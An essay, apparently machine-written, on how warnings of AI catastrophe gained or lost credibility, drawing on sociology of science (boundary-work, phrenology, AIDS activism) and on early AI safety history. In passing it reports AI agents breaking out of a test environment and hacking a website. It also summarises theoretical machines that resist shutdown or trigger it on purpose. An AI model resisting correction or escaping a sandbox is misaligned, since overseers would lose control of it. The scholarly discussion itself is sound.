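# How warnings of AI catastrophe came to be treated as credible or fringe

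## What is being judged when a warning about AI is called credible or fringe

Since the early 1950s, scientists and writers have warned that machines might come to outthink people, escape human control and do irreparable harm. Their audiences have never agreed on how seriously to take these warnings. The astrophysicist Martin Rees discussed them in *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about threats to civilisation. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that he placed the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had both written about runaway machine intelligence, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". In September 2026 the business magazine *Fortune* published Allie Garfinkle's *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*. Garfinkle wrote it after the resignation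 of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had announced that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Rees, whose verdict was unfavourable, and Garfinkle, whose verdict was favourable, judged slightly different things. Rees was judging the "singularity", a supposed moment at which technical progress becomes too fast to comprehend. He compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture, the sudden removal of the faithful to heaven in some Christian teaching about the end of the world. (Sociologists call setting science apart from its neighbours in this way boundary-work.) Vinge feared the singularity, while Kurzweil looked forward to it, expected it in 2045 and thought people would master it. Rees put both men on the fringe, so he was objecting to a forecast about speed rather than to alarm itself. Garfinkle was writing about alarm and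 how far it had spread.

The catastrophe claim is that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently remove human control over the future. Its standing is how seriously a given audience treats it at a given time, whether or not it is true. A claim is fringe to an audience that thinks it acceptable to dismiss the claim without answering it.

### The parts of the claim

People rarely argue about the catastrophe claim alone. It usually comes with a date and a proposal, and the whole package has five parts:

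1. Capability: AI may come to exceed human abilities.
2. Control: such AI may then escape the control of the people who made it.
3. Catastrophe: the result could be mass death, or a future in which humans no longer decide anything important.
4. Timing: this could happen soon.
5. Remedy: some particular response, such as a research programme or a halt to development, is the right one.

The best-known argument about capability comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make,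 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The worry about control begins with that proviso. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, used a deliberately silly example to explain why a machine might not be docile. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine then has a reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone from interfering, since interference means fewer paperclips. A modest target does not obviously help. A machine told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be perfectly sure of its count, so it has a reason to keep checking with ever more equipment. The example rests on two general theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not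 be kind. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, including staying switched on and gathering resources. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to act on the values of some person, institution or humanity at large.

Burden and colleagues summarise the case for worrying about AI catastrophe as it stood when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In their summary, AI will improve in a sudden jump, which will produce a single goal-directed system able to dominate the world; almost any goal it might have would lead to catastrophe; therefore building it without great care would too. Researchers sympathetic to the worry have since disputed nearly every step. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, argued that a sudden jump is unlikely because a slightly worse version usually precedes any new technology. Eric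 Drexler proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services with bounded tasks and no single agent in charge. Ben Garfinkel objected to the step from "almost any goal", because what most possible designs would do doesn't show what engineers will build. He pointed out that most possible aeroplane designs leave some of the windows open, yet engineers build aeroplanes with the windows shut.

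Burden and colleagues think the argument is still at least plausible. Christiano himself described how people might gradually lose control as many systems in daily use pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. Burden and colleagues' history is written from inside the field, though. They describe speculation maturing into "a rigorous, academic discipline", and their account appeared in a volume that Rees co-edited. They also call his scepticism in 2003 perfectly reasonable, on the ground that nobody then had a formal framework or observations to support such large claims.

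The outcome in the third part is often called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers some futures in which everyone survives. The catastrophe claim would include a disaster that killed a third of humanity and from which the rest recovered, but the term existential risk does not.

Two research communities work on the harms of AI, and they have often been at odds. AI safety focuses on preventing severe harm from advanced systems, including loss of control. AI ethics focuses mainly on documented harms of present systems, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. These labels are rough, and many people fit neither, as the title *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023) suggests.

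### Accepting one part and rejecting another

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a Royal Society meeting in London that year at which a reporter asked Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning, whether people could control an AI as capable as themselves. Hinton replied that this was like asking whether a child can control his parents, and that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect such AI before 2070, but he put himself "in the camp that is hopeless" about the outcome. When Bostrom asked why he went on with the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So he accepted that machines would match or pass people, doubted that anyone could control them and expected the outcome to be bad. But he did not think any of this was near, and he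 did not take the most obvious remedy, which was to stop his research. The harm he named was political systems using AI to terrorise people, which could happen without a machine escaping anyone's control.

Such a position is consistent. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), argues the converse, that the fundamental concern would remain even if ASI were many decades away. Rees took much the same view in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), where he wrote that people disagreed about how fast AI was advancing rather than where it was heading. By then he thought worries about AI were rising on the agenda "and rightly".

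The arguments of 2026 are also largely about timing. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The same day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), which argues that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but that the end-of-the-world scenarios are "absurd" and have made matters worse. Asking whether AI is dangerous would therefore not distinguish Marcus's position from Christiano's.

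Remedies vary just as much. Rees wanted guidelines for "responsible innovation". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to disclose more and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group does not think anyone can prevent superintelligence. A person might share all the group's fears and still think the plan unworkable.

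In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement in which it called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or plan, so the many senior researchers who signed it committed themselves to little more than the possibility of catastrophe. Their signatures are poor evidence for the standing of any forecast or policy. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, reproduces the statement but goes much further. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if such AI arrives this decade.

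Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence on where the split falls. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then compared each optimistic chain of reasoning with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of the pairs, compared with 37 per cent for AI and jobs. The opposing sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts.

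The paper compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that countermeasures have followed every past technology. Yampolskiy likened permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would take enormously complex software that stayed free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a mistake. Guests on one podcast are hardly a representative sample of the field, and the method captures what people say rather than why they believe it. Still, the result is evidence against the common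 suspicion that the two camps simply want different things.

### Who is judging, and how one can tell

The standing of a claim is always its standing with somebody. Three audiences have mattered most to this warning: researchers, the press and governments.

Among researchers, the signs of credibility are that journals and conferences accept work on the subject and that young scientists can make a career of it. Funding is another sign, though an ambiguous one. Grants attract some people who doubt the premise, but few would apply if it made them look ridiculous to their colleagues. When the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged ten million dollars in 2015 for academic work on AI safety, researchers applied for it "rather than mock him", as The New Yorker put it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) quotes a report from six years before Musk's pledge, in which a panel of the Association for the Advancement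 of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, described "overall skepticism" about any large-scale loss of control.

An article's tone, which can treat a warning as news or as a curiosity, and its choice of sources indicate how credible the press finds the warning. The amount of coverage is a much weaker sign. Garfinkle called Coxon's claim "apocalyptic and contested", and it reminded her of the Google researcher who declared in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient. Less than a month later, her own magazine ran Michael Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). In the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) presented extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself had imposed. The warning was "mainstream" in the sense that nearly everyone had heard it, but many of the people who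 wrote about it were still against it.

Governments show that they take a warning seriously through hearings and budgets, and more strongly through laws and permanent offices. Here too, some signs require more commitment than others. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, an earlier essay from the AI Futures Project. Reading it shows attention at a high level but commits the government to nothing, whereas an appropriation takes money from other purposes.

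### What standing is not

People who call a warning about AI credible or fringe are not judging whether it is true. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, likes to tell his colleagues about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the hope of power from the atom as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which was used in the atomic bomb about a decade later. The story shows that an eminent scientist can dismiss a correct idea as fringe, but not that this happens often. Russell picked it because he wanted AI researchers to take Bostrom seriously. Someone with the opposite purpose could pick from the many confident predictions in the history of science that came to nothing.

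A warning's standing is also different from public fear. Garfinkle thought the message of 2026 was old but the fear was new. She cited a colleague's explanations for the fear, which were that OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company's website, and that people were already anxious about jobs and data centres. Some of those causes bear on whether AI can escape control, but the electricity that data centres use does not. When the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, it was a sign of how widely the fear had spread, but not evidence that any laboratory director or legislator had changed their mind.

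A claim can have high standing even when experts disagree widely about it, because its standing comes from opponents feeling obliged to answer it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of existential catastrophe with LeCun's, which is effectively zero. A claim can also have high standing without anyone thinking the catastrophe likely. The most complete assessment that Burden and colleagues knew of put the chance at 5 per cent by 2070, which is improbable but, for most people, far too high to ignore.

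By this test, a hostile essay can be evidence that a claim has standing. The psychologist Steven Pinker published a long one in November 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". Pinker answered the claim, so he does not treat it as fringe in the strict sense, unless he wrote only because so many of his readers had begun to believe it. Such motives are hard to establish from outside, which is a reason to prefer signs such as hiring and budgets where records exist.

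### Eight dates, 1951 to 2026

- **1951:** The mathematician Alan Turing tells an audience in Manchester to expect machines, at some stage, to take control.
- **1965:** Good publishes the idea of an intelligence explosion.
- **1993:** Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), tells a NASA-sponsored symposium to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
- **2003:** Rees places Vinge and Kurzweil on or beyond "the visionary fringe".
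- **2009:** The AAAI panel reports its scepticism about an intelligence explosion and loss of control.
- **2015:** After a meeting in Puerto Rico, prominent AI researchers sign an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".
- **2023:** Senior researchers sign the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his warning makes headlines at major news organisations.

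## How sociologists study the line between science and speculation

When Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe", he was doing what earlier scientists had done to clergymen, engineers and people who read character from skulls. Sociologists usually analyse the practice with an argument that the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn set out in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). It has five steps:

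1. Nobody has found a fixed criterion that separates science from everything else. The features that scholars have proposed either turn up outside science or are missing from much of what scientists do.
2. People draw the line every day all the same. Schools teach chemistry and leave out alchemy, funding agencies pay some physicists and no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific.
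3. A lot depends on the result, because people who count as scientists get authority, jobs and money.
4. Science contains real tensions, so people can honestly describe it in opposite ways. It is theoretical and empirical, pure and applied, open for anyone to check and reserved for experts.
5. Speakers choose the description that best serves their goal against the rival they face. The line therefore moves with the rival and the goal.

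Gieryn defines boundary-work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to build "a social boundary that distinguishes some intellectual activities" as non-science. These characteristics may concern science's practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organisation. Because they are selected, a speaker can do boundary-work without saying anything false about science, just by leaving out what would help the other side.

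Gieryn expects scientists to do boundary-work when they want to expand their authority into another profession's territory, to monopolise authority by expelling rivals who also call themselves scientists, or to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of their work.

The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted science to expand in Victorian Britain, where scientists had few posts. He faced two obstacles. The Church strongly influenced education, and many people believed that self-taught mechanics had made the Industrial Revolution without help from science. Tyndall responded to the clergy by describing science as empirical and useful. He encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody carried it out. When he distinguished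 science from the work of mechanics, he described it as theoretical. He said brewers had learned the conditions of success but not the reasons for it, so they couldn't explain why their beer sometimes went sour. He also compared science to Homer's *Iliad*, which needs no practical use to justify it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of lying, since science really is both useful and worth having for its own sake.

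In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from open American research, and that August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. To protect scientists' autonomy, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that university research was basic science, separate from technology, and that the Soviet Union got its useful technology elsewhere, through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. But in the same report the panel linked the two, crediting basic science with America's technological lead and hinting that the government should pay more for it.

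### The phrenologists of Edinburgh

Gieryn's example of monopoly is early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where anatomists and phrenologists both claimed to be scientists. Phrenology began with the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, who held that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties, and that the size of each organ shows the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists therefore judged people's characters by feeling the bumps on their heads. The *Edinburgh Review* called this "trash, despicable trumpery", but phrenology's chief advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a genuine scientist until at least 1820.

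The anatomists and their allies accused the phrenologists of letting religious and political ambitions corrupt their judgement. Phrenologists explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration", and Combe thought their science could provide the basis for a true Christianity. He saw nothing improper in this, because he believed science could settle any question, including religious and political ones. Other scientists had reason to be alarmed, since they avoided conflict with the Church by leaving religion alone.

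The critics also said that nobody could test phrenology. Francis Jeffrey saw no reason why the brain should have an organ for the love of children and none for the love of horses, and he complained that phrenologists escaped refutation by equivocating. The philosopher William Hamilton tried to test Combe's belief that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton's experiments suggested the opposite. Combe kept his hypothesis and replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, concerned with approximate sizes felt by hand, so Hamilton's exact measurements were irrelevant. Hamilton thought it pointless to argue about a law that "defines no phenomena".

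Critics also accused phrenologists of bypassing experts and appealing to the public. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already shown their contempt for it and could not judge it fairly. He told audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose discoveries experts had at first denied.

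Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Phrenology threatened the anatomists' reputations and the university's division of labour, in which anatomists studied the body and moral philosophers the mind. Combe wanted scientific backing for his social reforms, which included training prisoners for occupations that suited the shape of their heads.

The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed discussion of their questions. The British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to give Combe a section on phrenology. Physiological psychologists later adopted some of Gall's ideas, but they did not admit Combe to the scientific community. An idea can therefore gain credibility while its advocates remain excluded,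 so a history of AI warnings has to track the standing of the warnings and of the people who gave them separately.

### How outsiders win credibility

People outside science also draw these lines. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn studied credibility contests, public disputes in which each side claims the authority of science or expertise for its own account. He argued that the authority of science comes from what happens "downstream", after claims leave the laboratory for courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. People there decide whom to believe using "cultural maps", which separate science from pseudoscience, ideology and faith. His cases include cold fusion, organic farming and two occasions when the US Congress had to separate natural from social science.

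People who lose disputes over what counts as science seldom reject science itself, and sounding scientific is not enough to win. The blog post *the conditions of credibility* quotes an essay by the historian and sociologist Steven Shapin, who observes that creationists and climate change deniers present their views with supposed facts, approved methods and a show of disinterestedness.

Shapin's *Cordelia's Love* (1995) is about what makes a claim credible. The title refers to the daughter in *King Lear* who tells her father the plain truth about her love while her sisters flatter him. She discovers, as The New York Review of Books explains, that a valid statement isn't automatically a credible one. In *Here and Everywhere* (1995), Shapin makes the larger point that people hold scientific knowledge largely on trust. A seventeenth-century English natural philosopher typically had no direct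 evidence of icebergs or American plants, and the director of a large physics experiment today does not know every part of it at first hand. When people lack direct knowledge, they have to judge a claim by judging whoever makes it.

There is no simple rule for deciding whose testimony to believe. In the London Review of Books, the historian Keith Thomas reviewed *A Social History of Truth*, Shapin's book on seventeenth-century England, and found exceptions to nearly all the usual tests of testimony. Consistent witnesses may have prepared a lie, confident ones may be tricksters, and knowledgeable ones may share a professional bias. Only integrity and disinterestedness counted with everyone as strong reasons to believe a witness, which helps explain why accusing someone of profiting from a belief is so damaging. Shapin warns against grand theories of credibility because the ways of winning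 it may differ systematically from one situation to another.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists in the United States won scientific credibility without scientific credentials. Epstein defines this credibility as the capacity to gain supporters for one's claims, to give one's arguments the status of authoritative knowledge and to appear as someone who can speak for science. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the activists wanted to change how researchers tested new drugs in clinical trials. More than a thousand people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and again at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990. These demonstrations got officials' attention, but a demonstration is a poor way to criticise the design of an experiment, so the activists also used four other tactics.

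- **They learned the language.** Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers. He later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.
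- **They spoke for the patients.** Researchers needed people to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and the activists convinced them that they knew what patients would accept.
- **They joined moral arguments to methodological ones.** Opening trials to women, minorities and drug users would be fairer, they said, and would also produce results that applied to everyone who might take the drug.
- **They took sides in an existing dispute.** Alvan Feinstein of Yale had distinguished in 1983 between "fastidious" trials, with uniform subjects and clean data, and "pragmatic" ones that reflect the mess of ordinary medical practice. The activists backed the pragmatic side, which already had respectable defenders.

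Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and researchers began to admit a wider range of patients to trials. Epstein cautions that medicine is more open to outsiders than most sciences are, and that the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class and well educated. Some activists came to support the fastidious trials they had once attacked, and a gap opened between those who had become experts and those who had not. Neither louder protest nor being right is enough on its own to explain how the activists gained standing.

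### Whose expertise counts

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) reject the phrase "lay expertise", which Epstein uses in his title, as a contradiction in terms. They argue that people with specialist ability but no certificate are simply experts, and that sociologists should treat expertise as something real that a person has or lacks. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the work intelligently with those who do it. An art critic who cannot paint, for example, has interactional expertise.

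Sociologists had shown that technical decisions should draw on more people than certified scientists, but they had given no reason to stop short of including the whole public. Collins and Evans try to solve this problem by drawing the line around specialist experience. This includes some people without degrees and excludes scientists who speak on specialities other than their own, whom Collins and Evans count with the general public. Vassilis Galanos's "expanding expert", whom people listen to on subjects outside his or her proven expertise, would get no special hearing. Under their proposal, everyone keeps a citizen's right to a say in what should be done.

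Collins and Evans also give a reason to distrust confidence. The "core-set" of scientists who work directly on a disputed question often has only about a dozen members, and they are slow to become certain because they keep hearing one another's counter-arguments. Scientists less involved in the research learn about the dispute from simplified accounts and make up their minds sooner.

The catastrophe claim fits this scheme awkwardly. Nobody has dealt with an AI that permanently escaped human control, so nobody has contributory expertise in that. People can reasonably disagree about whether the closest experience is training large models, attacking computer systems, or studying how institutions manage dangerous technology. People who dispute the risk can therefore easily end up arguing about who belongs in the core-set.

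Collins and Evans point out that politicians have to choose their advisers before the scientists agree, but people can often tell who the real experts were only in hindsight.

### Demarcation, framing and the Overton window

Philosophers call the question of where science ends the demarcation problem. Karl Popper answered that a scientific theory must be one that observations could refute. Larry Laudan objected that this standard counts a crank's claims as scientific if they are testable, even when they are false. In 1983, the year of Gieryn's article, he called demarcation a pseudo-problem and proposed asking instead whether a belief is well founded. Gieryn asks where people draw the line in practice and why. The philosophical and sociological questions can both apply to the same remark. When Jeffrey said that phrenologists evaded refutation, he helped to shut out a rival group, but he also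 made a reasonable criticism, and calling it boundary-work does not answer it.

Framing means presenting a subject so that one aspect of it stands out. Epstein notes that social movements do this, as do scientists, doctors and the media. A politician who describes AI as a race with China is framing it, but he is doing boundary-work only if he also uses the description to place someone inside or outside science.

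The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. It applies to policies rather than to claims about the world. A legislature might come to regard a pause in AI development as an ordinary proposal because voters fear for their jobs, even if most members still dismissed human extinction from AI as science fiction.

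### Does the approach explain anything?

The concept of boundary-work can easily be used to redescribe known events without explaining them. Saying that the anatomists won because they drew their line effectively adds nothing if the only evidence that they drew it effectively is that they won. Gieryn's three occasions suggest when scientists will draw lines, but not whose line others will accept.

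Gieryn's own material includes a case in which boundary-work failed. From 1866 Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, and he argued that the engineers had closed their minds to new scientific ideas. He resigned in protest in 1882, and the engineers' recommendations prevailed. The historian Gieryn cites points out that the engineers already held high office. Since Tyndall was a skilled advocate, rhetoric alone cannot explain the result. In Edinburgh, too, the phrenologists' opponents had the support of the bodies that controlled posts and lecture halls. Boundary-work begins to explain a change in standing when an analyst can identify such resources without inferring them from who won.

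Gieryn is less convincing on Tyndall's success. He says Tyndall's campaign seems to have improved the fortunes of science, and notes that by 1914 civil research received two million pounds of public money, or 3.6 per cent of civil spending. But Tyndall died in 1893, and many other things could have increased funding over the next two decades. Finding out how much the rhetoric contributed would require comparing cases with similar rhetoric and different outcomes.

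Another worry is about symmetry, the rule that accepted and rejected claims need the same kinds of explanation. Under this rule, an analyst can't say that phrenology failed because of its politics while anatomy succeeded because it was true. The sociologist Stephen Cole complained in 1992 that researchers who worked this way had not produced a single example of social processes influencing the content of science. Thomas Kuhn, the historian whose work had inspired many of them, called the claims commonly attributed to them "deconstruction gone mad".

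Shapin replies that using the same methods to explain two beliefs does not make them equally true. He also denies that social influence is contamination. Somebody has to decide whether an unexpected result refutes a theory or can be set aside for later, and people make such decisions using habits and purposes they share with a community. Hamilton and Combe disagreed in this way about the cerebellum. The measurements mattered to their dispute but could not settle it while they disagreed about whether exact measurement was relevant.

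This approach lets an analyst say how people treated the evidence, but not whether they treated it well. Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, suggests a stronger connection between credibility and evidence. He treats a scientist's credibility as an indirect indicator of how reliable the scientist's reports are, much as a microscope image is an indirect way to study a specimen. This indicator is useful as long as it is backed by checking. Scientists can often check a report of an experiment, but they cannot check a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe in the same way, so a forecaster's credibility is weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable.

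Collins and Evans also distinguish between finding political influence in science and approving of it. Shapin's research had shown that local politics influenced what Edinburgh's scientists saw in the brain, but Collins and Evans say it would still have been wrong for those scientists to consult local politicians about the brain's structure. In *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins told Physics Today that his group had always regarded science as a craft embedded in society, and he recalled having described scientists as "the foremost experts in the ways of the natural world". He and Evans admit that they have no timeless proof that specialists should have the last word on esoteric science, but they say they prefer a society in which specialists do.

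Gieryn thought that neither interests nor strains, his word for the tensions inside science, could alone explain how scientists describe their work in public. An explanation based only on interests assumes an implausibly gullible public and thoroughly cynical scientists, and one based only on strains assumes that scientists are indifferent to authority and money. He proposed that strains make several descriptions available and interests guide the choice among them. This is a sensible account of why Tyndall said different things to different people. But it leaves out evidence, so anyone who uses it to explain a change in a claim's standing should also check whether the evidence changed and whether the audience knew.

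### A coding guide

A researcher can look for boundary-work in a speech or article by asking who draws the line, against whom, on what basis and for what purpose. In an invented example, a professor of computer science tells a newspaper, "Those of us who build these systems work from measurements, and talk of machines wiping us out belongs in a novel." A researcher could code this statement as follows.

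| Question | Answer | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line? | A professor who speaks as a builder of AI | "Those of us who build these systems" |
| Against whom? | People who warn of extinction | The professor puts their warnings with fiction |
| By what feature? | Reliance on measurement | "work from measurements" |
| To what end? | Unclear without context | Nothing in the sentence |

The last answer takes the most work. If the professor were competing for research money with the people who issue such warnings, monopoly would be a plausible code. If a legislature were considering limits on the professor's research, protection of autonomy would be more likely. A coder who doesn't know whether either is true should leave the answer blank, because guessing at a motive would assume what the study is meant to find out. The same applies to a campaigner who tells a newspaper that only people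 without shares in AI companies can judge the danger.

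## How AI researchers first rejected the warning and later built a field around it

Turing, Good and Norbert Wiener all warned that machines might get out of hand, but for decades almost nobody researched the problem. Turing had worked out much of the theory of computing before anyone built a modern computer, and Good had helped him break German codes during the war. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. If, as Shapin argues, people judge a claim by judging whoever makes it, they should have taken the warning seriously from the start.

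### Why credentials were not enough

Turing called his 1951 Manchester talk "a heretical theory" and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon* for the idea of machines in control. Wiener was more troubled, and wrote in a 1960 essay that as machines came to operate at "a higher and higher psychological level", the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer" (quoted in Wang, *Contesting AI Safety*, 2024). Good's paper on the intelligence explosion followed in 1965.

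The early warnings gave other scientists little to work on. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing had defended conjectures because, as Burden and colleagues quote him, "they suggest useful lines of research", but his conjecture about control did not suggest any. A computer scientist who accepted all of Good's argument in 1965 still had no machine on which to study the problem and no formal statement of it.

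AI also progressed slowly. As late as August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that AI scientists openly called the pace "somewhat disappointing". Researchers who had spent their careers trying to make programs recognise everyday objects had little reason to fear that programs would soon outwit them.

This explanation is partly guesswork, because researchers seldom write down why they ignored an idea. But it fits what happened next, when people with much weaker credentials got further once they had organisations and problems to work on.

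### The outsiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in 2000. At first he wanted to build superintelligent AI himself because of the good it could do. He expected the first machine able to improve itself to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so everything would depend on whether it was "Friendly", by which he meant reliably benevolent. He then proposed a standard for such a machine's goals, called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, and would act where those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he did not specify how much agreement would be enough. The institute eventually gave up trying to build the machine and concentrated on the dangers.

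The institute also claimed a respectable predecessor in Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with his 1965 argument before stating the institute's aim of reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom had a university post, but he was a philosopher and did not build AI systems. He published the paperclip example in 2003, two years before he founded his institute at Oxford.

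The work of these groups looked more like philosophy or decision theory than like the AI research of the time. For example, Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues later studied a machine that has an off switch and chooses whatever action scores highest. They found that no score its designers could give to being switched off would make the machine simply let people correct it. If the score is too low, the machine will resist being switched off. If it is too high, the machine will behave badly on purpose so that somebody presses the switch. If the designers try to make the machine indifferent, it has a reason to gamble, and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails.

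The groups published much of this on their own websites, as preprints, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. The forum was quick and open to anyone who had read enough to argue, but it was a poor way to reach AI professors. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". Like Rees, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, made a religious comparison, likening the suspicion to what one feels about "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion".

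### How the critics drew the line

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. None came from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site chosen partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA.

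One of its three subgroups dealt with loss of control. Horvitz and Selman describe its subject as concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised in science fiction, and they report scepticism about "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". They name Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov, but not Turing, Wiener or Good. This is the kind of selection Gieryn describes, and it made the warning look like something only outsiders believed.

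The subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The chairs gave no argument for the low likelihood, though they remarked elsewhere that progress had been slow. In the same paragraph where the panel rejected the warning, they reported a shared sense that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". People who believed the warning would later do some of the research the panel asked for.

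Andrew Ng, who had sat on that panel, had led Google's deep learning project and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day suffer from overpopulation there, but "it’s just not productive to work on that right now". He did not see how the software his colleagues were writing could lead to anything malevolent. Translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He therefore thought human-level AI would need quite different algorithms, and that it might be hundreds of years away.

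He kept to this view. In an email to Garling, quoted in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (2015), he called the hype about killer robots "an unnecessary distraction" from the loss of jobs. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

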